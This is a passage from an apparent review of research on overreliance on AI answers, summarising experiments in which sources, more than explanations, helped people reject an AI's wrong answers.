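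Text that is unpleasant to read can still contain signs that an answer may be wrong. R1's text for the integral problem contains several doubts about whether a rule it had used was valid. If such doubts appear more often when R1's answer is wrong, they could help a patient reader judge the answer, and a summary would probably remove them. This explanation would not require the text to be faithful, but Palod and colleagues did not test it.

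### Sources and contradictions

An explanation can offer evidence that the reader can check, rather than a better argument. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave each person four right and four wrong answers, with an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

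| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 points |

The negative differences arise because Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

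When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated how well it justified the answer almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51). Asking for more explanation may not help either. In a preliminary study, 16 people used follow-up questions to challenge ChatGPT or ask it for more detail. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

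Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer in most cases.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations disproved them, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The gap may reflect other differences between the questions, since only three had contradictory explanations and the researchers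 had not planted the contradictions.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also supports showing people evidence rather than explanations. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of why the detail was correct. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People judged about as accurately with the paragraphs as with the full article, but with the explanations they accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be safer for complex details.
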